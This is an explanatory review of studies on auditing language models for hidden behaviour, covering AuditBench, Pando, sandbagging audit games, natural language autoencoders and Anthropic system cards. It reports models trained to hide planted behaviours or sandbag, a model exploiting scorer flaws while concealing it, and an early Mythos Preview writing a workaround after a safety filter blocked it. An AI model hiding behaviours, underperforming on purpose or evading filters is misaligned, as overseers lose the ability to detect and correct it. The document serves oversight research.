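In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong or subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. They taught half of the models their behaviour through example conversations and the other half through invented documents that described it. They then trained each model not to disclose its behaviour, using one of two methods. One method proved more effective than the other.

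The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under audit, and in most audits it also had one extra tool. At the end it listed ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each of 13 tool configurations.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. It has the model continue raw text outside the chat format. A helper model wrote many openings, ran them and passed the results to the investigator. Two other black-box tools with a helper reached 53.2% and 51.6%. One has the model write the user's next message, and the other supplies the first words of the model's answer. Without the helper, all three tools did about as well as chat alone.

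The five white-box tools were a sparse autoencoder, two kinds of steering, a technique that translates activations into likely words, and an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They did not include natural language autoencoders, for which Anthropic has a separate auditing result. How much the five tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

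| How the model learned its behaviour | Training not to disclose | Average change from white-box tools |
|---|---|---:|
| Documents | Less effective | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Less effective | Almost none |
| Documents | More effective | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | More effective | −3.8 points |

The gain in the first row is from 40.2% to 46.9%, while the best black-box tool reached 86.6% on the same models. The white-box average also combines some very different tools. Activation oracles and one kind of steering were the most useful, while steering towards honesty reduced success across all 56 models to 22.3%.

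A regulator wouldn't need a model's weights to use the best tools, but it would need more than the public chat window. With the weights, it could run these tools without the developer's help, which is a good reason to want the weights even if interpretability adds little.

The success rates rest on a looser standard than a regulator could use. An investigator succeeded if any one of ten guesses was right, whereas a regulator has to state one conclusion and defend it. Every model also had something to find, so AuditBench can't measure how often a tool would lead an investigator to report a problem in a model that has none.

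### When evidence doesn't help the investigator

Some tools produced relevant evidence without improving the investigator's results. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

It is easier to confirm that evidence fits a hypothesis than to think of the hypothesis. For example, one group of models cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder found relevant features, about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and never checked for the cheat.

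A tool can also distract the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator spent its time on these false leads. It also left other tools unused. In two-thirds of the audits where it could have the model continue raw text but had no helper, it never tried this.

The sparse autoencoder did help the investigator find a bias against AI regulation. On one model with this bias, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone, and in 8 with the autoencoder added. The autoencoder's features pointed to AI governance, so the investigator asked about AI policy until the bias showed. However, the activation oracle led to success in 14 of the 16 audits, and two black-box tools in 15.

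Part of the gap is probably due to the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than the best models of late 2026. A stronger agent might make better use of a sparse autoencoder, but it would probably also ask better questions in ordinary chat, so it's not clear that white-box results would improve more than chat results.

### Models that explain themselves truthfully, falsely or not at all

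When an investigator with a white-box tool succeeds, the tool may not be the reason. If the model would explain its hidden rule to anyone who asked in the right way, the investigator may simply have asked well. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder in *Pando*, and trained 720 small models in a way that removes it.

Each model makes a yes-or-no decision based on ten facts. In one scenario it decides whether to violate a safety policy, and the facts include whether logging is on and how risky the request is. The researchers trained each model to follow a random rule that used one to four of the facts. For example, a model might answer yes only when oversight is low, logging is off and the risk is above 70. They trained a third of the models to explain their rule truthfully, a third to give a false explanation that cited other facts, and a third to give only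 the decision.

The investigator saw ten cases with the model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool. GPT-5.1 used this to write a rule, and GPT-4.1 applied the rule to predict the model's decisions in 90 other cases. The score was the share of those predictions that were correct.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a white-box tool can help. Let $D$ be the cases the investigator has seen, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the model's decision on it. The best possible predictor is right with probability $A$ if it uses only $D$, $V$ and $X$, and with probability $A_W$ if it also uses $W$. The gain from the tool lies within these limits:

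$$0\le A_W-A\le\sqrt{\frac{I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}{2}}.$$

The conditional mutual information $I$ measures how much the tool's output reveals about the decision beyond what the investigator could already work out. If the investigator can already work out the decision from a truthful explanation, $I$ is zero and no tool can improve the prediction.

To see why, suppose the investigator thinks the chance of a "yes" is $p$, and the tool's output changes this to $p_W$. Average accuracy can't rise by more than the average size of the change, $|p_W-p|$. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits that average change based on the amount of information in the output. The limit isn't very strict. A gain of five percentage points requires at least 0.005 nats of information, and learning the result of a fair coin toss provides 0.69.

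The zero on the left means that extra information can't hurt an ideal investigator, who would ignore anything useless. AuditBench's investigator was not ideal, and on half the models it did worse on average with a white-box tool than without one.

The table gives the percentage of decisions that the investigator predicted correctly in *Pando*, with 90% confidence intervals of about two points either way.

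| Added to the ten cases | No explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the explanation was truthful, asking for it worked better than any white-box tool. When it was missing or false, only the gradient-based methods helped, by about 3 to 5 points. A gradient measures how strongly the model's output would respond to a small change in each part of the input, and relevance patching is a refinement of this method. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

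This is probably because gradients respond to what the model does with a fact, while the other tools mostly detect that the fact is there. The researchers checked how well each tool's scores separated the facts a rule used from those it ignored. Both gradient-based methods had an AUROC above 0.79, but the sparse autoencoder's was about 0.5, the same as guessing.

On models with false explanations, knowing what kind of rule to look for helped about as much as relevance patching, the best white-box tool. A simple program that never looked inside the models was told that every rule was a decision tree, and it took a vote among sampled trees that fitted the ten cases. It scored 78.5%, almost the same as relevance patching.

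White-box tools helped most when the investigator had few cases to work from. With three cases, relevance patching added about 10 points when the explanation was missing or false. This suggests that a regulator would gain most from looking inside a model when it can run only a few tests, for example because each one takes the model days.

Zhong and colleagues also asked an AI agent to improve the investigator. The agent tried 78 versions in about 25 hours, including some that used sparse autoencoder features. The best version beat relevance patching by only one or two points, mostly within the margin of error. This result is discouraging for those who expect automated research to improve the tools quickly, though it comes from a single attempt on very small models.

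### Whether language models can read weights

An examiner that could understand weights directly wouldn't have to choose inputs and record activations. In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, could work out what small networks did from their raw weights. Others reproduced this for networks that play games, and found that Astra did no better than chance once they shuffled the weights. A critic objected that the report conflated reading a small network's weights unaided with analysing a larger model by writing and running code.

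In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested these abilities separately. They trained small networks on simulated patients to predict death within a month of a brain haemorrhage. Astra had to find a relationship planted in some of the networks, such as a risk that rose only when two laboratory values were both high.

When Astra could only read the weights, it found the relationship in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights. On networks with 3,457 weights it was unreliable, finding the link between two laboratory values in only one of three runs. Astra wrote that it could not carry out the calculations it had planned. When Liu and Yang gave it a tool for running calculations, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks with up to 38,401 weights. It did equally well whether the tool gave it the weights or only the network's predictions.

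The researchers then set a task closer to a regulator's work. One network was trained on records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65, so it underestimated their risk. With the calculation tool, Astra found the affected group in all six runs, three with the weights and three with only the predictions. On a comparable network without this bias, Astra raised one false alarm in three runs with the weights and none in three without them.

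A simple script that used only the predictions found the group in less than a second, although it put the age boundary at 70. Liu and Yang designed the script's search knowing what form the group took. As with the program in *Pando*, that knowledge made up for the lack of access to the model's internals.

These results are good evidence that a language model can audit a small network by experimenting on it, but weak evidence about auditing a frontier model from the outside. The clinical networks had at most 20 inputs, so Astra could explore how the predictions changed across the whole range of patients. Nobody can do that with every prompt a language model might receive, so millions of experiments could still miss a rare trigger. The Llama model used in AuditBench is also nearly two million times larger than the largest network Liu and Yang tested.

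The number of tests an examiner can run may explain why internal access helped a little in *Pando* but not here. *Pando*'s investigator had ten randomly chosen cases, while Astra could run any number of experiments. Liu and Yang point out that in another study of clinical networks, an examiner with few queries and no calculator did worse than one that read the weights.

Astra's results also depended on its instructions. It declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks when given a one-sentence instruction and no tools, often arguing that the tasks had no unique answer. It declined none when given a paragraph telling it to make reasonable choices and continue.

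### A search for deliberate underperformance

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested examiners on a harder problem, which included sound models that they could wrongly flag. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged, meaning that they underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a particular cue. The other three were sound, but two of those had odd, harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to decide which models were sandbagging.

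In the first phase, the examiners had 160 hours of working time. They could read the models' answers, try different prompts and use deception probes. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could fine-tune the models. The percentages are the examiners' estimates of how likely each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
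| Oak | Underperformed on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Sound | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Sound | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Sound | 95% | 95% |

The examiners classified only one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. At first they accused all three sound models and were confident that only Cedar was fit to deploy. Yew's ordinary mistakes looked suspicious because the examiners had expected a more capable model, but Yew was a padded copy of a small model they already knew to be sound. Their confidence percentages may be exaggerated, because the rules rewarded confident answers.

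The examiners relied mainly on outside tests in the first phase and would have done somewhat better by trusting their probes. The probes gave Cedar clearly raised deception scores across many tasks, but the examiners weren't sure the probes were detecting deception. They had good reason for doubt, because double negatives set off the probes on both Baobab and Oak. One probe on Oak also failed a basic check, since its scores did not rise when the examiners told the model to underperform. A regulator could likewise have internal evidence that turns out to be right but that it can't defend at the time.

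The rules also favoured the internal methods, because the team that built the models was allowed to prepare them for outside tests but not to train them against internal detectors.

Fine-tuning was the most effective method. The examiners trained a model on one correct answer to a test and measured how much its score rose. Cedar's large gains convinced them that it was sandbagging. They ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking challenges, but a later analysis found that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. Baobab was not sandbagging, but it gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the examiners continued to suspect it.

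A regulator could treat that false alarm differently depending on what it needs to know. Baobab wasn't hiding anything, but it could do better than its first score indicated. If the regulator only needs to know how capable a model is, the higher score is useful whatever the cause, but the regulator has to check that training hasn't taught the model something new. Oak's score would have risen by about 35 points, even though the cue that ended its underperformance added only 13.

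Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate an error rate from ten models, including five from a practice round, and one examining team. The exercise does show that skilled examiners with weeks to work can be badly wrong in both directions.

### Whether planted behaviours resemble real ones

All these comparisons rely on behaviours or rules that researchers planted, which may be unusually easy or hard to find.

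*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives the clearest reason to think that specially trained test models make looking inside too easy. The researchers compared the activations of 33 test models with those of the same models before the extra training. The differences revealed the subject of that training even when the text was unrelated to it. An AI agent that could see these differences identified the training goal much more often than agents limited to outside tests. The researchers conclude that the traces are artificially strong, because ordinary training mixes many kinds of data and goals.

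In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's training method affects what interpretability tools find. They made 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes or a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They trained each quirk using seven methods, adjusted so that the quirk appeared about equally often. If the tools measured only how strongly a model showed its quirk, the training method should have made little difference to their results.

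The training method made a large difference. The most realistic method, which worked the quirk into one of the original model's own training stages, often produced the models that were hardest to interpret. The team then trained 96 more models on the outputs of models that already had the quirk, most of them from the first group. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the first group but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned from them. This may be because the unnatural style of the original training data leaves traces that a model doesn't pick up when it learns only from another model's answers.

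The tools also generally worked best when the examiner could compare a test model with the original. A regulator could ask a developer for an earlier version of a frontier model, but it wouldn't know whether that version already had the same problem.

Planting a behaviour can also damage a model. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reports such damage in 80 of the *Pando* models. Their chat quality fell to 85.7% of the original model's, and they scored only 46.7% on naturalness of reasoning, which measures how hard it is to tell a test model's written reasoning from the original's. Training the same rules into fresh copies by another method prevented much of this damage.

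The damage affected what examiners could learn. One of the released models gave no explanation when asked for one, so outside questioning was unlikely to work. The technique that translates activations into likely words also improved most on the models whose general knowledge and chat quality had recovered most. On 19 of the *Lottery* models, the same technique revealed more of the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

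That pattern didn't hold everywhere. Wang and colleagues audited 163 new models with planted medical biases about gender, age or race. The gender bias was less visible in the activations of models that kept more of their chat ability, while the race bias was more visible in models that kept more of their medical accuracy. White-box tools helped the auditor find the race bias, but steering made the age bias harder to find. These are correlations, so they don't prove that the damage to the models' abilities caused the differences, or suggest a simple way to correct for it.

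Some models barely show the behaviour planted in them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that only seven of the 13 AuditBench models it checked showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. When a model hardly shows a behaviour, we can learn little about the tools from an examiner's failure to find it. The paper's method, which fine-tunes a limited number of a model's parameters, worked on all seven, so this is another case where access to the weights was useful for fine-tuning.

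### Which way the results are biased

Interpretability would probably score lower on real frontier models than on test models. Behaviours that arise in ordinary training are unlikely to leave traces as concentrated as those in test models, and the more realistic methods in the *Lottery* study often made quirks harder to read. Damage to test models may instead make some tools look worse than they are, but this effect varied too much to assume that it offsets the overestimate.

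AuditBench probably overstates how well outside testing works, too. Some of its models flatter users so openly that an investigator can identify the behaviour by chatting with them, and a developer would probably catch this before release. The best black-box tool also did especially well on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, perhaps because the tool has them continue raw text, which resembles that training. A frontier model with an accidental fault may never have read a document describing it, so the tool may work less well there.

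A regulator therefore can't tell from these studies whether looking inside would have a larger or smaller advantage on a real model than in the studies. If rare triggers and expensive tests make outside testing much less effective, internal methods could add more than they did here, even if they also succeeded less often. Current results give no good reason to expect a large advantage, but they don't rule one out.

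Better test models would reduce the uncertainty. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each interpretability method on models made in many ways, including models that learned their quirk from another model's answers. A regulator should also ask for results on harmless models with strange habits, because double negatives alone set off the probes in the UK exercise.

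## What developers have found inside frontier models

Commercial frontier models have no deliberately planted behaviour that examiners can check their findings against, so examiners need another way to show that they have read a model's activations correctly. Anthropic has tried to do this with its Claude models, partly by using natural language autoencoders, which it introduced in May 2026.

### From an activation to words and back

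The autoencoder's two parts, the verbalizer that describes an activation and the reconstructor that rebuilds it, both start as copies of the model under study, which itself stays unchanged. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the two copies by repeating four steps:

1. Run the original model on a text and record its activation at one token, usually at a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
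2. Insert the activation into a fixed prompt for the verbalizer, where a word would normally go, and have the verbalizer write a description.
3. Give the reconstructor only the description and have it produce a list of numbers.
4. Measure how far those numbers are from the real activation. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error, and reward the verbalizer for descriptions that keep it small.

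An untrained copy of the model produces nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word, so the researchers first trained both copies on guesses written by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude read snippets of text and guessed what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

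where $h$ is the real activation, $\hat h$ is the rebuilt one and $\bar h$ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the score is 0.70.

The rebuilt activations captured 30–40% of the variation after the head start alone and 60–80% after full training. The missing 20–40% matters most to an examiner trying to show that something is absent.

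The score could also have risen because the two copies had learned to pass information through the wording or order of the text rather than its meaning. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely on their meaning, though the descriptions could still be wrong.

### English prompts, Russian replies

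The best example of an internal reading that became a finding concerns a visible fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. They sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language, and nobody at Anthropic knew why.

In one transcript, the user's message mentioned vodka, and the model replied in Russian. The word "vodka" probably did not prompt the switch, because the descriptions of the model's activations already mentioned Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

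The researchers then counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language in five transcripts, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. Each time, the descriptions mentioned the language the model would later use well before the switch, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. If the mentions of Russian had been invented, stray mentions of other languages should have appeared too.

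On very thin evidence, the model seemed to fixate on the idea that the user's first language was not English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that faulty training examples had caused this. If someone had translated a foreign prompt into English but left the reply in the original language, a model trained on the pair would learn to look for faint signs of the user's "real" language. They later found training data that matched this description.

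The researchers got their hypothesis from the descriptions of the activations, but the evidence for it came from the champagne test and the faulty examples. A regulator could cite both even to a developer who considered the autoencoder worthless. However, finding matching examples in the training data doesn't prove that they caused the fault. The decisive test would be to retrain the model without those examples and see whether the foreign replies stopped.

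In another case from the same audit, a reading was only partly confirmed. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

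Circuit tracing supported the first conclusion by showing that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model was still reading the problem. The tracing didn't establish whether the model had planned to deceive, which is what a regulator would most want to know.

### Changing the description to change the answer

When no training record can confirm a reading, researchers can test it by steering, which worked about half the time in the rhyme experiment. A more direct test, replacing Opus 4.6's activation outright with one rebuilt from the mouse description, didn't change the rhyme. The same replacement worked on Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the model's planning.

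A second experiment gave better evidence. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and used that edit to steer the model. It then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it in a random direction. This edit contained neither "odd" nor any number, whereas the edited description in the rhyme experiment contained the word "mouse", so steering there might simply have promoted that word.

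However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt. It didn't appear when the researchers tried the same prompt through Anthropic's public interface, so an outside tester would not have seen it.

### Signs that a model suspects a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also measured how often Opus 4.6 seemed to recognise a test without mentioning it. They took 50 random tokens from each of its responses, generated a description for each token, and had a second model judge whether the description showed awareness of being tested. They flagged a transcript if at least one description did. Two of the researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge model 97% of the time.

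Anthropic reports that this method flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, although the model never voiced suspicion in them. It also flagged 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, but less than 1% of ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test.

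Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers could only check whether the measurements moved in the expected direction. They compared tests with real use, and they also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers also steered the model towards and away from awareness of testing, and the measurements rose and fell as expected. This is weaker evidence than it seems because they had built the steering direction from a prompt telling the model it was being tested. The autoencoder may only have been describing the concept they had just added.

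The researchers warn that a measured rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. The rule for flagging transcripts shows why. If the checking model wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, it would flag

$$1-0.999^{50}\approx 4.9\%$$

of transcripts in which the model suspected nothing. With 200 descriptions per transcript, the figure would be 18%.

The method can also underestimate test awareness. In the blackmail scenario, it detected awareness less often than the model openly stated it, apparently because the 50 tokens tended to miss the short passage where the model did so. The results are good evidence that signs of test awareness are more common in tests than in real use, but a regulator shouldn't write a threshold such as "below 10%" into a rule.

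### What the reconstruction score leaves out

The researchers checked the descriptions for invented details by comparing them with the model's input text. Broad claims were right more often than specific ones. One description of a text about Korean history correctly identified the subject but named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true.

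False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat during training even as the reconstruction score improved. The score is also a poor guide for comparing models. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 scored lower than those for two smaller Claude models, yet its descriptions were the most informative in four of five tests.

After publication, people mainly disputed whether the score showed that the method worked, not the score itself. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a forum post, reports a similar score, 0.712, for Anthropic's public autoencoders on fresh data.

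*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment that replaced the guesses used for the head start with entirely implausible statements. The autoencoder, built for a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, still reconstructed activations nearly as well as one that started normally, even though 99.3% of the statements it produced were implausible. The usual descriptions may therefore owe much of their plausibility to the guesses Claude supplied at the start.

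A description can identify an activation without giving much information about it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment with a closely related method in which descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying the same activations. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore evaluates each claim in a description separately, which is closer to what a regulator needs.

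Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the method on questions with known answers. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, read blog posts, old books and essays by learners of English, then asked it for the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essay writer's native language. They worded each question in 32 ways, and with almost every wording the model answered more accurately from descriptions of its activations than from the text. The descriptions therefore contained information that the model had but didn't report when asked.

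This advantage may be smaller for an examiner with a strong model. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B when it simply read the texts.

Another of their tests was closer to a regulator's problem. In 30 multiple-choice questions, a black square marked the right answer, and in the 31st it marked a wrong one. If the model got the last question wrong, the examiner had to decide whether the square had misled it. The descriptions improved on this test early in training and then plateaued, and none of the changes Bazzani and Mossing made to the method helped.

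On some other tasks, such as identifying a book's period, the descriptions became less useful with longer training, even though reconstruction kept improving. A regulator therefore couldn't rely on the reconstruction score to choose between two autoencoders.

Invented details may be easier to reduce. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final stage of training that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, which made the claims about the text substantially more accurate. An earlier attempt to do this throughout training had made the descriptions vague and hedged. The training can reward only claims that someone can check, so it's unclear whether it also makes claims about the model's reasoning more accurate.

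### A hidden motive and a harder test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their method helps an examiner find a planted motive. Their test model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study described 52 flaws in the automated scorers used to train language models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these flaws and to conceal this. An AI agent had to discover that the model knew its odd habits exploited known flaws in the scorer.

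Without access to the training data, agents with a natural language autoencoder succeeded 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. The agents with the autoencoder had help that a regulator wouldn't have, because the researchers read the layer where an earlier study of the same model had found the relevant feature. Autoencoders that read a later layer described individual habits but never mentioned the scorer.

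When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, search alone worked well and adding the autoencoder did not improve the results. The training records were more useful than the activations, as with the Russian replies.

A broader test, on behaviours that nobody had planted, had more discouraging results. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduced a system that looks for odd behaviour in ordinary transcripts, changes the prompt, and measures whether the behaviour changes. In one example, misleading parameter names caused Google's open model Gemma to make a coding mistake, so renaming the parameters should have prevented the mistake.

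They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict the effect of each change. It always had the transcript, and in some runs it could also use a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or an activation oracle. None of the tools improved its predictions. The result held for two models under study and three families of predictor.

The tools sometimes helped. For Gemma's coding mistake, the description of the activations pointed to the right cause. In other cases, the descriptions left out the important information or misled the predictor. They usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them.

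Most of the researchers on this study work at Anthropic, which uses the same tools to assess its own models before release. They point out that those assessments involve more sophisticated behaviour, on which the tools may work better. They also acknowledge that most case studies in Anthropic's system cards don't compare the tools with reading the transcript alone, so it is unclear how much the tools added. They conclude that causal claims based on the tools "should only be treated as suggestive evidence."

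### Internal evidence in system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview relies heavily on evidence from inside the model to describe what it was doing, but much less to assess how dangerous it was.

Anthropic searched training transcripts for sparse autoencoder features linked to concepts such as deception and cheating. It flagged a transcript if a feature's peak activity was in the top 1% relative to a reference set, grouped the flagged transcripts, and had staff read the most worrying ones. In one, a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model looked for files that showed how its work would be graded. Staff found the transcript through the features, but anyone reading it could see what the model had done.

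Evidence about what the model knew is harder to use. An early version of Mythos Preview tried to include a dangerous permission setting in a script. When a safety filter blocked it, the model agreed that the filter was right, then wrote a workaround anyway. Features for secrecy and policy violations were active as it did so, but the natural language descriptions indicated that the model considered the workaround legitimate.

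Anthropic interprets the features as showing that the model was getting around a check, but not that it thought this was wrong. That may be correct, but an examiner could have reported concealment with only the sparse autoencoder, or good faith with only the descriptions. Anthropic is less careful in the card's summary, which describes what appears to be the same incident along with two others. There it concludes from the features that the model knew its actions were deceptive.

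The fact that a feature is active also doesn't show which way it pushed the model. When Anthropic's researchers strengthened features linked to breaking rules, the model became more likely to take destructive actions in some situations. In others it became more cautious, apparently because it focused more on the risk.

Anthropic used internal evidence most directly in judging its testing. In about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, the company found signs that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested. It considered this rate low enough, together with its other evidence, to believe it had a reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model's behaviour in unusual situations. If the 29% figure is no better calibrated than the figures for Opus 4.6, it can't support the claim that the true rate is low.

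The main decisions were based on the model's behavior. Anthropic withheld the model from general release largely because it was good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The company rated the risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It attributed the increase to greater capability and the new uses this allowed, not to worse alignment.

Before using the model widely inside the company, Anthropic also spent 24 hours checking it for dangerous behaviour. The checks included an automated audit in which staff suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. Staff found no coherent harmful goal during the checks, but they missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only when they used the model under monitoring.

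Anthropic also uses internal evidence in a supporting role in later system cards. It reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions and that internal analyses indicated the model knew they broke the rules. Karvonen and colleagues' caution applies if a regulator infers that this knowledge affected the model's actions. Anthropic began its summary of Claude Opus 5's alignment assessment with an automated behavioural audit. It linked a risk judgement for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

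The cards also suggest that test awareness has had a limited effect so far. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's activations largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this distinction had only modest effects on its behaviour. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes a similar result for that earlier model, which misbehaved modestly more in some ways when Anthropic suppressed its awareness of being tested. He agrees with Anthropic that this awareness isn't distorting its results much yet, but expects future models to recognise tests more often and say so less often.

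### What the weights alone would have shown

Anthropic made these discoveries with access to far more than a finished model. A regulator with only the final weights could have reproduced some of them.

| Result | What it needed besides the final weights |
|---|---|
| Cause of the Russian replies | An early version of the model and its training data |
| Model worked out 491 before using the tool | No company records |
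| More signs of test awareness in tests than in real use | Real users' conversations |
| Secrecy features during Mythos Preview's workaround | An early version and a record of the incident |
| Hidden motive of the Haiku test model | No company records, but knowledge of which layer to read |

The regulator would also have to train an autoencoder for each model it examined, unless one was already available. Anthropic has released its training code and autoencoders for open models such as Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The main stage of training the Gemma autoencoder took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, and an autoencoder for a frontier model would probably need far more computing power.

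Using an autoencoder also takes a lot of compute, because it writes about 500 tokens to describe a single activation. Describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for longer transcripts. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the compute needed by averaging neighbouring activations and describing them together. This helped reveal fabrications that ran through a whole passage, but it made it harder to find a secret word that appeared mainly at one point.

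Access to earlier versions of a model would help even without training data. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) compared models trained to conceal a secret word with the original model. They recovered the word for most of the models by describing the difference in activations. A regulator could compare successive versions of a frontier model in the same way, but the difference would be harder to interpret because ordinary training changes many things at once.

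The Russian replies show why a regulator should ask for training records as well as weights. With the early version's weights, an outside examiner could have run the champagne test and shown that the model was inferring the user's native language, but couldn't have found the faulty training examples. To find those, the regulator could describe the suspected fault and have an independent examiner search the data on the developer's premises, so it wouldn't necessarily need a copy of the whole training set.

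## Whether an examination can show that a danger is absent

Anthropic knew about the Russian replies before it looked for their cause. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release also has to worry about faults nobody has noticed. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret than one that finds something. For example, Anthropic's 24-hour check of Claude Mythos Preview missed the model's most concerning behaviours.

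Amodei wrote in 2025 that because people can't see how models work, they struggle to rule out dangerous behaviour. The argument that current methods can't certify absence is a more precise version of this. A certificate would need:

- complete coverage, meaning that the examiner has accounted for everything in the model that could produce the danger;
- a known miss rate, meaning how often the method overlooks a danger that is there;
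- validity on inputs that nobody has tried.

No current method supplies all three. Contrary to the argument, a regulator could manage without one of them if the other two were strong enough. A sound mathematical proof, for example, has no miss rate to measure, and doctors use screening tests with known miss rates without understanding everything in the body. At present, though, all three are weak.

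### How much of a model anyone has examined

In the same essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. He thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case Anthropic had found at most about 3% of those in Sonnet. Anthropic had also traced only a few circuits, and expected a model to contain millions.

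Those figures date from April 2025, and it is still hard to say how much of a model an examination has covered. In late 2026, Barez and colleagues described an imaginary team that analyses 30% of a model's computations and finds no deception circuit. The circuit could be in the other 70%. The example also assumes that someone could measure the 30%. Counting features doesn't solve the problem, because autoencoders trained from different random seeds produce different lists of features, so the total is unclear.

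An examiner could look only at the features that seem most relevant, but might then miss others that contribute to the danger. Barez and colleagues describe a safety team that checks the 1,000 features most related to malice and finds none that causes deception. Features with innocent labels, which the team would have skipped, might still contribute to it.

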